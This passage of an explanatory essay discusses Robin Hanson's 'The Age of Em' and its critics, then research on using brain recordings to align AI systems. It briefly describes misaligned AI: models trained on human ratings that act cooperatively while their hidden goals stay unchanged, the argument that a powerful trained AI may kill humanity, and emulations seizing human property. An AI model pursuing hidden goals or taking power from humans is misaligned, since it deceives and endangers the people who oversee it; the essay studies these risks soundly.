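| 625 million | $2 | Nothing |

Hanson expects wages to settle within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, or between $2 and $8 an hour in this example, by the time ems of 1,000 different people compete for jobs. A human programmer who needs $15 an hour to live on would be out of work once there were more than about 11 million programmers. At $8 an hour, though, 39 million programmers would together earn $312 million an hour, up from the original $50 million. Hanson likewise expects wages to take a larger share of world income even though nearly every worker is poor.

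Most extra pay for talent would disappear too, because a brilliant lawyer would cost no more to copy than a janitor. Employers would therefore hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now.

None of this could start until ems cost far less than the $40,000 an hour estimated for present hardware.

### Clans, speeds and one-day lives

An employer who can copy anyone will copy the best worker available. In his *Book Review* (2016) on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines a company with a thousand programming jobs to fill. It finds one very smart, hard-working programmer and copies her a thousand times. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a *clan*, and expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Their members would be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. Members of the same clan would trust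 each other more than identical twins do, so the clan would borrow money, negotiate wages and take part in politics as a unit.

Ems could also run at different speeds, at a cost roughly proportional to the speed. Hanson's typical em thinks 1,000 times faster than a human. A robot body would have to be about a millimetre tall to feel natural to her at that speed. She could meet other ems comfortably in virtual reality only if their hardware was within about 15 kilometres. A signal takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel that far and back, which feels to her like a tenth of a second, close to a human reaction time. Hanson thinks the era might last a year or two by the clock, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years. An em running at five times human speed, the likely limit for the first emulations, would experience it as five to ten years.

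Most em work would be done by *spurs*, copies that an em makes at the start of a workday and that end or retire when the task is done. In Alexander's example, a hospital saves a surgeon after one good night's sleep and loads a fresh copy whenever the last one gets tired, so it never again pays for her to sleep. If an em otherwise works 12 hours of each subjective day, as Hanson suggests, using spurs roughly halves the cost of her labour. He puts the saving at a factor of two or three. The disadvantage is that a spur's experience ends with it, so nobody learns from the work.

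Hanson also expects longer-lived ems to become uncompetitive, because their minds would grow inflexible within a few subjective centuries. They could retire by running more slowly. Alexander supposes that running at human speed costs $100 a year and that an em has saved $10. At a thousandth of human speed, she would need 10 cents a year, which her savings would earn at 1% interest. She would experience one week about every 19 years, and would have to hope that em civilisation lasted long enough for her to enjoy her retirement.

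### Monthly growth and rich humans

The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, and Hanson's working figure for the em economy is one month. He bases it on factory output and past growth rates. Factories today take one to three months to produce machines equivalent to the ones they contain, and ems would let them produce workers just as quickly. If growth speeds up as much as it did when farming replaced foraging, or industry replaced farming, the economy will double in a week to a month. At one doubling a month, it would be about 17 million times larger after two years.

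The economist Bryan Caplan, a friend and colleague of Hanson's, calls this the book's "single craziest claim" in a list of ten objections on Econlib (2016). He argues that zoning rules alone could prevent such growth, and so could shortages of natural resources. Hanson replied that people could have raised similar doubts before the earlier jumps, and that growth rates had twice increased more than fiftyfold. Caplan answered, in Bet On It's *The Age of Em*, that growth this fast would have to overcome "an accelerating series of bottlenecks". Caplan's argument is stronger, because a factory may be able to reproduce its own machines in a month, but it also needs mines, power stations and permits. However, free copying would push wages down even if the economy took several years to double.

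Ordinary humans couldn't earn wages in this world, but they would own much of it at the start. If someone's investments grew as fast as the economy, $10,000 would become about $41 million in a year. Someone who owned nothing would still have nothing, so Hanson advises people to hold assets that don't depend on their wages. He hopes that ems will treat humans roughly as people now treat pensioners. People rarely rob or kill pensioners, partly because doing so would threaten the laws and markets that everyone relies on. Human safety would therefore depend mostly on ems' interest in keeping property rights secure, although Hanson also expects ems to feel some gratitude.

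Caplan thinks the pensioner comparison fails because ems live so fast. If each em generation has a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and 100 generations pass in a human year, the chance of losing everything within that year is

$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 39\%$$

Hanson answered only that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen after the first year or two. Caplan invented the 0.5% figure, and the risk might fall as the two groups got used to each other. But the weakness he found is real, because an arrangement that looks stable to ems for a thousand years may last only one human year.

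### Which people and which habits spread

Even if every scan is perfect, em values could end up far from humanity's, because Hanson's economy needs copies of only 1,000 people out of eight billion, or one in eight million. If 99.9% of people refused to make a copy of themselves that ends after a day's work, eight million would still agree, 8,000 times as many as the economy needs. Those who refused would be left out of the workforce, with little effect on what employers could do.

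Hanson uses studies of today's productive workers to guess what the few people chosen for copying would be like. He expects them to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, calm and extraverted, and more often married and religious. In his account, farming societies needed strong social pressure to make people accept hard work and hierarchy, and that pressure has weakened as industry has made people rich. He expects this trend to reverse because ems would be poor again. They would put more weight on honour, order, religion and work, and less on leisure, travel and variety, though their attitudes to sex would probably stay relaxed.

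Selection would also act within a clan, since copies of one person diverge as they gain experience. It would most threaten good conduct that no customer, employer or court rewards. Suppose two copies of the pharmacist each cost $2 an hour to run. One still phones the doctor about odd doses and fills 10 prescriptions an hour, at 20 cents each. The other has lost the habit and fills 11, at 18.2 cents each. If competition pushes the price down to 18.2 cents, the careful copy earns $1.82 an hour and can't pay for her hardware. Her kind of pharmacist would disappear even though nobody copied her badly or edited her values. The result would be different if pharmacies had to pay for the harm their mistakes caused, because the phone calls might then save more than they cost.

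Competition could select even for attitudes to death. Hanson expects ems to see the end of a spur as a part of their lives they choose not to remember, much as someone might forget a party. Philosophers disagree about such cases. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) cites a survey about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly more than a third of philosophers thought or leaned towards thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer that she dies. Ems could compete without this question being settled, but people who regard ending a spur as death would make no spurs and would lose work to clans that did.

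Hanson doesn't call any of this a catastrophe. Poor ems would not be hungry, sick or dirty, and they would spend their leisure in spectacular virtual surroundings. He argues that productive people tend to be happier, so trillions of ems would find their lives worth living. He also points out that our farming ancestors would have disliked much about modern life. He says that before readers disown their descendants, they should try to see the em world as its residents would.

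Alexander admits that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to a world of happy people who work 18 hours a day. But he notes that the society in *Brave New World* also has plenty of food and little crime, and he thinks people are entitled to defend their values even if those values are provincial. The ems' approval would be weak evidence that nothing important had been lost, because employers would have picked them from the small minority of people who like such a life.

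### Copies that sacrifice themselves for the clan

Shulman thinks competition would favour *superorganisms*, which are more extreme than Hanson's clans. A superorganism is a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Its managers could load every copy from the moment when a worker performs best, as the hospital does with its rested surgeon, which Shulman estimates might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. They could also improve workers by trial and error, as in Salamon's plan, and delete the many copies that ended up impaired or mentally ill. Ems who wanted to go on living would try to escape this treatment, so a superorganism could undercut them. With wages close to the cost of survival, even a small advantage would drive them out.

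His most striking example is a war between two powers in which whoever attacks first will destroy the other but lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Individuals who care about their own survival would face a 90% chance of death. For a superorganism, the loss would be like an ordinary day's deletions, and if its population doubled every month, it would regain its full size in a little over three months.

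The same loyalty would help limit the slow drift of an emulation's values. If each copy runs only briefly before a fresh one replaces it, billions of copies can keep the motives of one saved state. Shulman suggests that countries that distrust each other could use joint teams of such copies to enforce treaties. A tyrant could also use them as a police force whose loyalty would never change. The outcome would depend on whose values were in the saved state, so he recommends carefully selecting and testing the first emulations.

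He also describes what might happen if no group gained that much control. If an alteration raises output but carries some risk of insanity or changed values, clans that refuse it fall behind, and eventually most of the survivors have accepted it. Shulman cites Nick Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, which warned that unrestrained competition could largely remove happiness, conscious experience and humour from the future. People may value these things for their own sake, but when every worker lives close to subsistence, a trait is a handicap if it uses computing time without raising output enough to pay for it.

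Hanson replies to Shulman in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain. Organisms and small teams largely have them but nations mostly don't, which suggests that the difficulty increases as groups grow. A clan that kept going back to one saved em would also lose what its copies had learned in different jobs. It could get most of the same gains from ordinary contracts. For example, an em could agree before making a copy that the copy would run only as long as it earned enough to cover its running costs. Hanson accepts that copies of one highly trained worker would coordinate somewhat better than strangers, but sees no reason for this to spread to a whole civilisation.

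Hanson's reply is convincing for everyday work but weaker for war. A soldier who broke her contract might be beyond the reach of any court, and an army whose members truly didn't mind dying would have an advantage that is hard to buy.

### Whether ems would stay human

Caplan thinks Hanson's ems are too much like ordinary people. Since employers could copy anyone, he asks why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who have almost no private life and never complain. He also expects most people not to regard ems as human, so the law would let their creators enslave them. He concludes that ems selected for docility would pose no serious threat to humanity, which would remove his worry about stolen property.

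Hanson points out in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, that the first scans would be destructive, so the people scanned would either have to expect decent treatment as ems or die against their will. He adds that slavery has been rare in history, and *The Age of Em* argues that low wages would leave slave owners with little profit. He also thinks docile workers aren't especially productive. He models ems on the few hundred most productive people alive, who aren't motivated by fear of pain.

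Caplan replied that these people are free to quit. He pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit and built a bomb quickly because they feared execution. He also argued that an owner who doesn't know what a slave can do will set impossible quotas and waste workers by punishing them, but an owner with thousands of copies of the same person would know almost exactly what that person could do. This is a good reason to think threats would work better on ems than on past slaves. But one weapons programme is weak evidence that terror produces the best work in general, and workers in most skilled jobs can do a lot of harm by quietly holding back.

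If Caplan is right, selection would make ems safer for their owners mainly by picking obedient people. A docile em would be aligned with whoever gave her orders, even a tyrant.

Alexander worries about how employers would edit ems. Hanson already expects some ems to accept tweaks that reduce their interest in sex, but Alexander thinks employers would go much further, with permanent stimulants to stop workers' minds from wandering and a switch to control their brains' reward centres. He sees this as a step towards an economy where companies trade only with each other and no person benefits. The final ems might look vaguely human but want to think only about the task in front of them.

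Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* that human habits exist because they were useful. He says breaks make even well-motivated people more productive, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love and friendship help people keep the relationships that work depends on. Alexander, he adds, has a demanding job and writes long essays in his spare time, so he is just the sort of person who would be worth copying almost unchanged in an em economy. But Hanson gives no assurance about the long term.

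His argument works better against removing large parts of the mind at once than against gradual trimming. A commenter on the same post imagines an em that does the same work with 10% less computing power. No company would have a reason to refuse it, and the researchers who made it could live on the licence fees while they looked for the next 10%. After 20 steps, the em would need only 12% of the original computing power. Hanson gives good reasons to think that some of what these researchers removed would turn out to be useful, but nothing ensures that usefulness and human value would still coincide as the trimming continued.

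### What has changed since 2016

Hanson's assumption about AI has held up worst. He informally asked experienced researchers how far their own part of AI had come in 20 years, and they typically said 5–10% of the way to human ability. At 5% every 20 years, reaching human ability would take 400 years. Alexander objected at the time that surveys of hundreds of researchers gave estimates of less than 50 years. He added that engineers usually find their own way to do something before they can copy the biology, as they did with cars and aeroplanes. So far AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation, which supports his view.

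Hanson had put the chance that the book would be a useful guide, without assuming its premises, at 5% or more. After it appeared, he raised this to 80% in a post on Overcoming Bias, because he thinks it very unlikely that one team will suddenly invent a machine able to do nearly all mental work. He expects AI to take over jobs gradually, and human minds to stay better at some of them. Cheap ems could then win back much of the work that humans had lost. He thinks the book would still be relevant if ems earned only 10% of world income.

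Part of this has held up, because several companies have stayed within months of each other and none has taken over the world. But language models are much more general than a slow collection of separate tools. They are also so much cheaper than any em on present hardware that no employer would pay for an em to do the same work. Hanson's reasoning about copies and wages still applies, but to AI systems, so competition selects among products that companies have designed and trained, rather than among ems that at least started out as people.

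Hanson was still giving talks on the subject a decade after his book came out (*The Age of EM*, Hanson 2026). By then he had extended his view of changing values to AI in general. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025) responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In Hanson's paraphrase, they argue that we can learn little from training about what a mind will want once it is far more powerful, and that most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us. Hanson thinks the same argument would condemn any future in which people don't stay as they are, since natural selection and culture will change our biological descendants too. He doubts that happiness is rare among possible minds, that training is no guide to later behaviour, and that people could influence AI only at the beginning.

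The argument works against anyone who fears every change in values, but the size of the change and the starting point also matter. Children inherit human brains and grow up among people who can object to what they are becoming. An AI trained mainly on reward might have neither advantage, and a language model trained on human writing is somewhere in between. Hanson also says he doesn't see why clock time should matter, compared with the number of events that the important minds live through, but clock time matters a great deal to humans who would have to watch a thousand years of em history in one year.

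In the comments on a repost of Hanson's essay, Vasco Grilo quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AI development to dog breeding. Breeders have made most dogs friendly by deciding which ones reproduce, and Boudry argues that companies and customers have the same control over AI because they choose which models to develop and release. If he is right, competition need not favour ruthless minds while humans do the choosing. The argument is less reassuring about Hanson's em economy, where clans would pay for their own copies and humans would be retired.

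Hanson doesn't welcome every change. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he asks people to save cherished parts of their culture from civilisations that might replace theirs and discard those parts, and says this request breaks modern taboos. A reader replied that preserving an old culture is in tension with introducing new technology. *The Age of Em* contains the same tension, since its ems would give up much of the leisure and variety that its readers cherish.

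## Using brain data short of a full emulation

A human emulation may be decades away, but researchers can already record brain activity while people read, talk or make decisions. Some of them want to use these recordings to improve imitation learning. The basic reason, according to Donoso's *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that a person's actions contain only part of the information in the brain activity that produces them. Scanners capture this activity incompletely, but the recordings may still include information that never shows up in the person's actions.

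A brain recording might show whether a shop assistant hands in lost wallets out of honesty or because of the security camera. This would provide some training signal for an AI trained to imitate them to learn the right motive.

### How much each source reveals

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) compares these sources in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The brain figures come from experiments in which a program worked out what someone was saying, seeing or trying to do.

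| Source | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Speech | 39 |
| Overt behaviour, upper limit | 10 |
| Implanted electrodes | 6.6–13.3 |
| Functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain | 3.2–7.0 |
| Scalp electrodes, while spelling freely | 1.3 |
| Functional ultrasound | 0.09 |

The first two figures come from separate estimates that are hard to reconcile, since speech is itself behaviour. Still, an hour of talk seems to reveal more than an hour in a scanner, and it costs far less to record. The comparison is unfair to brain recordings because it counts only what a program recovered of a particular message, picture or movement, and ignores anything else, such as a signal that the person felt tempted. Mineault and colleagues think brain data are worth collecting when they provide more bits per dollar than behaviour does, or when behaviour can't reveal the information at all. They list intent,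 malice and moral judgement among the things that are hard to observe.

A full brain scan contains far more data than a person's speech because a brain stores the results of a lifetime. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, reports that images of one cubic millimetre of human cortex filled 1.4 million gigabytes. Most of that is raw picture data, so a fairer figure is the 2.7 million gigabytes that an emulation would need for the state of its synapses. The speech of a pharmacist who talks for two hours a day for 50 years carries about 0.64 gigabytes of information, roughly four million times less. This ratio overstates how much more a scan contains about her values, since much of what the synapses store is unrelated to them. A scan also shows a brain that has stopped working, so it can't show which motive was active when she made a particular choice.

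### Imitation with access to the brain

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth proposes giving an imitator the demonstrator's brain signals as an extra input. He wants to keep training from producing a predictor more intelligent than the person it imitates, a possibility that worries Yudkowsky. Signals from just before the demonstrator acts make her action much easier to predict, so extra intelligence improves the imitator's predictions less.

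At first the task would be too easy, because signals from a fraction of a second before an action may already contain the choice, and the imitator could read it off without learning how she makes decisions. The engineers would therefore supply older and older signals as training went on. With signals one minute old, the imitator has to work out the last minute of her thinking. Wyeth hopes it would do this by simulating her.

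Wyeth insists on starting with an untrained network because a large language model may already have knowledge and abilities far beyond the demonstrator's, and a little extra training might not remove them. If the method failed in a network trained from scratch, the result would at least probably not be much smarter than the demonstrator. A commenter described making approximate copies of people by giving language models very long prompts. Wyeth replied that fine-tuning such a model was unlikely to produce an emulation that generalises properly, and that prompting was worse.

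In a note added to the proposal, Wyeth says the biggest obstacle is that outside events also affect what the person does. Suppose the pharmacist reaches for the phone because it has just rung. Brain signals from a minute earlier can't contain the ring, so an imitator that had only those signals would have to predict phone calls, customers and everything else that affects her. Older signals would leave more to predict. Training would then reward the general intelligence that the method is supposed to make unnecessary. To prevent this, the engineers would have to give the imitator everything relevant that she sees and hears, which Wyeth thinks would require a very carefully constructed environment. He doesn't know how difficult that would be. A room simple enough to record completely would also leave out most situations in which her values matter.

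Another commenter pointed out that the imitated person's brain state would keep changing and that researchers presumably couldn't observe it, so the imitator might need much more data to compensate. The method would also sacrifice a lot of capability. Wyeth guesses that pure imitation lags behind reinforcement learning by more than a constant factor, so adding a fixed multiple of computing power would not close the gap. His plan therefore works best if governments pause the more dangerous kinds of AI research. He also suggests a modest use that needs only twenty seconds of accurate emulation: the emulation could warn its original that she was about to regret a step in her reasoning.

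### Experiments that train models on brain data

Wyeth's proposal has not been tested experimentally, but researchers have trained models on brain data in simpler ways. They often call these models "brain-aligned", which means only that a model's internal activity can be used to predict a brain's, not that the model pursues anyone's goals.

*Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) describes the usual method. The experimenters take a trained speech model and feed it the audio a volunteer heard in a scanner. They add a layer that predicts the volunteer's scan from the model's internal activity, then adjust most of the model to reduce the prediction error. They train a separate model for each volunteer. The scans are the training target, so the finished model can work without a scanner. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026)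 reports that a speech model tuned on brain scans needed less data and generalised better.

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tested whether this resemblance to brains affects how well models handle language. They used three small language models and scans of people reading a Harry Potter chapter or stories from a radio programme. They trained one version of each model to predict the scans well and another to predict them badly while staying equally good at predicting text. A control version was trained like the second, but with the scans in shuffled order. On more than 200 language datasets, the version trained to predict scans badly did worse overall than the control. The version trained to predict scans well beat the other fine-tuned versions in every area of language. The results were inconsistent for one of the six combinations of model and stories.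 Merlin and Toneva counted how often one model significantly beat another, so their main result doesn't show how large the gains were.

Training a model on brain data can also make it perform worse. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026), tuning vision models on brain data made them more like the brain but consistently lowered their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test.

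Brain signals can also serve as a reward. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used a program that turned neural responses into a continuous reward for a simulated robot arm, which had to move objects around obstacles. The arm did significantly better than one that received only occasional rewards, and about as well as one with a detailed reward written by hand. Nobody had to describe good movement, but moving objects around obstacles is very different from making moral decisions, such as who gets scarce medicine.

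The experiment most relevant to human values found no benefit. Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, trained three language models on scans of people reasoning about moral questions, on written moral judgements, or on both. The first step was to make the models match the brain scans more closely, and the training did not significantly improve that match. Mineault and colleagues suggest that there may have been too little data. The models were also small and old, so this is weak evidence against the idea, but none of the more recent experiments described here tests values.

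### How many examples a brain recording is worth

Gains from brain data have been modest so far, and Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, warn that some may have little to do with brains. Training a model to match almost any extra signal, even structured noise, can stop it from fitting accidents in its main data. They built a simplified mathematical model to work out how many ordinary training examples a set of brain recordings can replace. If the recordings are worth $v$ extra examples and the engineers already have $n$, the share of examples saved is

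$$\frac{v}{n+v}$$

In this model, $v$ approaches a fixed limit as both kinds of data grow. If the limit is 10,000, the recordings save half the examples for engineers who have 10,000 of their own, but only 1% for those who have a million. Developers train language models on hundreds of billions of tokens or more, so brain data would add almost nothing to the models' general skill. The limit is also inversely proportional to the square of the mismatch between what the task requires and what the recording captures, so doubling the mismatch cuts the limit to a quarter.

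The benefit of brain data comes from learning what the brain ignores. The pneumonia model that learned to recognise hospitals might have done better if brain recordings had shown that radiologists' brains didn't respond to the marks that identified the hospital. Brain data could help with values in a similar way if an honest person's brain ignored whether a camera was on.

Brain data should therefore be most useful where examples are scarce, as they are for the power test. But no pharmacist has suddenly gained control of a country's medicines, so nobody has recorded a brain in that situation. Mineault and colleagues suggest recording people during games that involve cooperation and ethical choices, such as Diplomacy. Games could put players in unfamiliar positions of power, though people may behave differently when the stakes are real.

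### Rough emulations

A more ambitious plan is to build a working model of a whole brain from recordings of its activity and the accompanying behaviour, without copying each neuron. Participants at the 2024 Foresight workshop called this "lo-fi" emulation, and Mineault and colleagues call the result an embodied digital twin. It would have a simulated body and learn from brain activity, unlike the digital twins that researchers make from interviews.

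The builders would first train a network to predict the next moment of brain activity and behaviour from earlier ones, much as a language model predicts text. They would then connect it to the body and train it further in a virtual world, to cover situations missing from the recordings. This stage could use reinforcement learning, with the usual risk of rewarding the network more for succeeding than for resembling the person.

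The case for such a twin assumes that brain data rule out more unsafe ways of behaving intelligently than behavioural data do. Mineault and colleagues say this premise needs careful examination. In one experiment they describe, researchers used behaviour alone to train a network to move a virtual rat's body the way real rats moved, and the network's activity came to resemble activity in the rats' own movement circuits. Brain recordings might add little in such cases. They might add more for motives, which are harder to infer from movement.

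Rao reports Mineault's estimate that a million hours of brain recordings would correspond to about a trillion tokens, which may be close to enough for this kind of training. Mineault and colleagues counted about 100,000 hours in public archives, from many people and several species. The largest share of those hours comes from patients being monitored for epilepsy. These recordings might be a start on a generic brain model, but they contain very little about any one person.

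Workshop participants guessed that a rough mouse emulation would take four years and at least $20 million, and a human one seven years and $1–2 billion. One working group estimated 20 years for a comprehensive human model. Participants put the cost of a high-fidelity human emulation at $2–4 billion, but Schons estimated about $100 billion for a first human wiring map alone, so all the workshop's cost estimates may be too low. Participants also worried about how a rough emulation would behave in situations unlike its training data. Other imitators share this weakness, because a rough emulation also learns by imitation, though from better data.

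### Mapping the circuits behind reward

Brain data could also help designers who don't want their AI systems to imitate anyone. Marblestone and Payne argue that today's practice of rewarding answers that people rate highly shapes a model's behaviour but seems to leave its hidden goals untouched. They compare such a model to a sociopath who acts cooperatively without caring about anyone. Mammals have several reward circuits deep in the brain, sometimes competing, that steer many species towards bonding, parenting and play. If designers understood these circuits, they might be able to write rewards that make an AI system care about people.

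Mineault and colleagues describe two features of natural rewards that could be useful. Many rewards shrink as an animal gets more of them, as water does once the animal is no longer thirsty. An AI system with a similar limit would have less reason to turn the whole world into paperclips, as the AI in a well-known thought experiment does. Animals can also learn new standards from each other. A young songbird remembers its tutor's song, and its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when its own singing comes out better than expected.

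In the standard theory, these neurons signal the difference between what happened and what the animal expected:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $V(s)$ and $V(s')$ are the future rewards the animal expects before and after the event, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Researchers who could measure $\delta$ and estimate $V$ could solve for $r$. Suppose a patient thanks the pharmacist, the pharmacist's expectation goes from 5 to 4, and $\delta$ is 2. With no discount, the reward from being thanked is $2 - 4 + 5 = 3$. This method might reveal what someone finds rewarding when behaviour alone can't. It is harder in practice because different neurons carry different signals, and rewards change with hunger, age and company.

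Marblestone and Payne want the US government to spend $150 million over five years on complete wiring maps of five small mammals' brains. The animals are a male mouse, a female mouse, the monogamous prairie vole, the territorial tree shrew, and the naked mole-rat, which lives in unusually cooperative colonies. Comparing the maps could show which circuits are associated with which social habits. The plan calls for a full map of the male mouse by the end of the second year, although other estimates give 10 to 15 years for a mouse. It also assumes about $30 million per brain, whereas the Wellcome Trust expected proofreading alone to cost billions. Payne runs E11 Bio, which is developing the cheaper methods that the plan relies on.

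Even complete maps of brain circuits might not show what those circuits reward, since some signals, like those behind the oxytocin bursts in nursing mothers, don't travel through synapses. Comparing brains with AI models may not reveal the brain's goals either. Mineault and colleagues cite a study in which a model trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted brain activity equally well in people who spoke only English.

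A more basic objection is that circuits that suit a mammal may not suit an AI system. Mineault and colleagues accept that the right values for AI may differ from human ones, partly because humans and AI systems with the same drives might compete for the same things. Human drives also include aggression and a desire for power. Byrnes's version of the plan, as they quote it, is to find the drives behind human social and moral instincts, "make some edits" and install the result in AI. But to make those edits, designers would have to decide which drives are good and how strong each should be, so they would be describing values again. They would also have to choose what should set off each drive in a system with no body, parents or young. A prairie vole bonds with one partner, but an AI system that served millions of people would need to care about far more of them than any mammal does.
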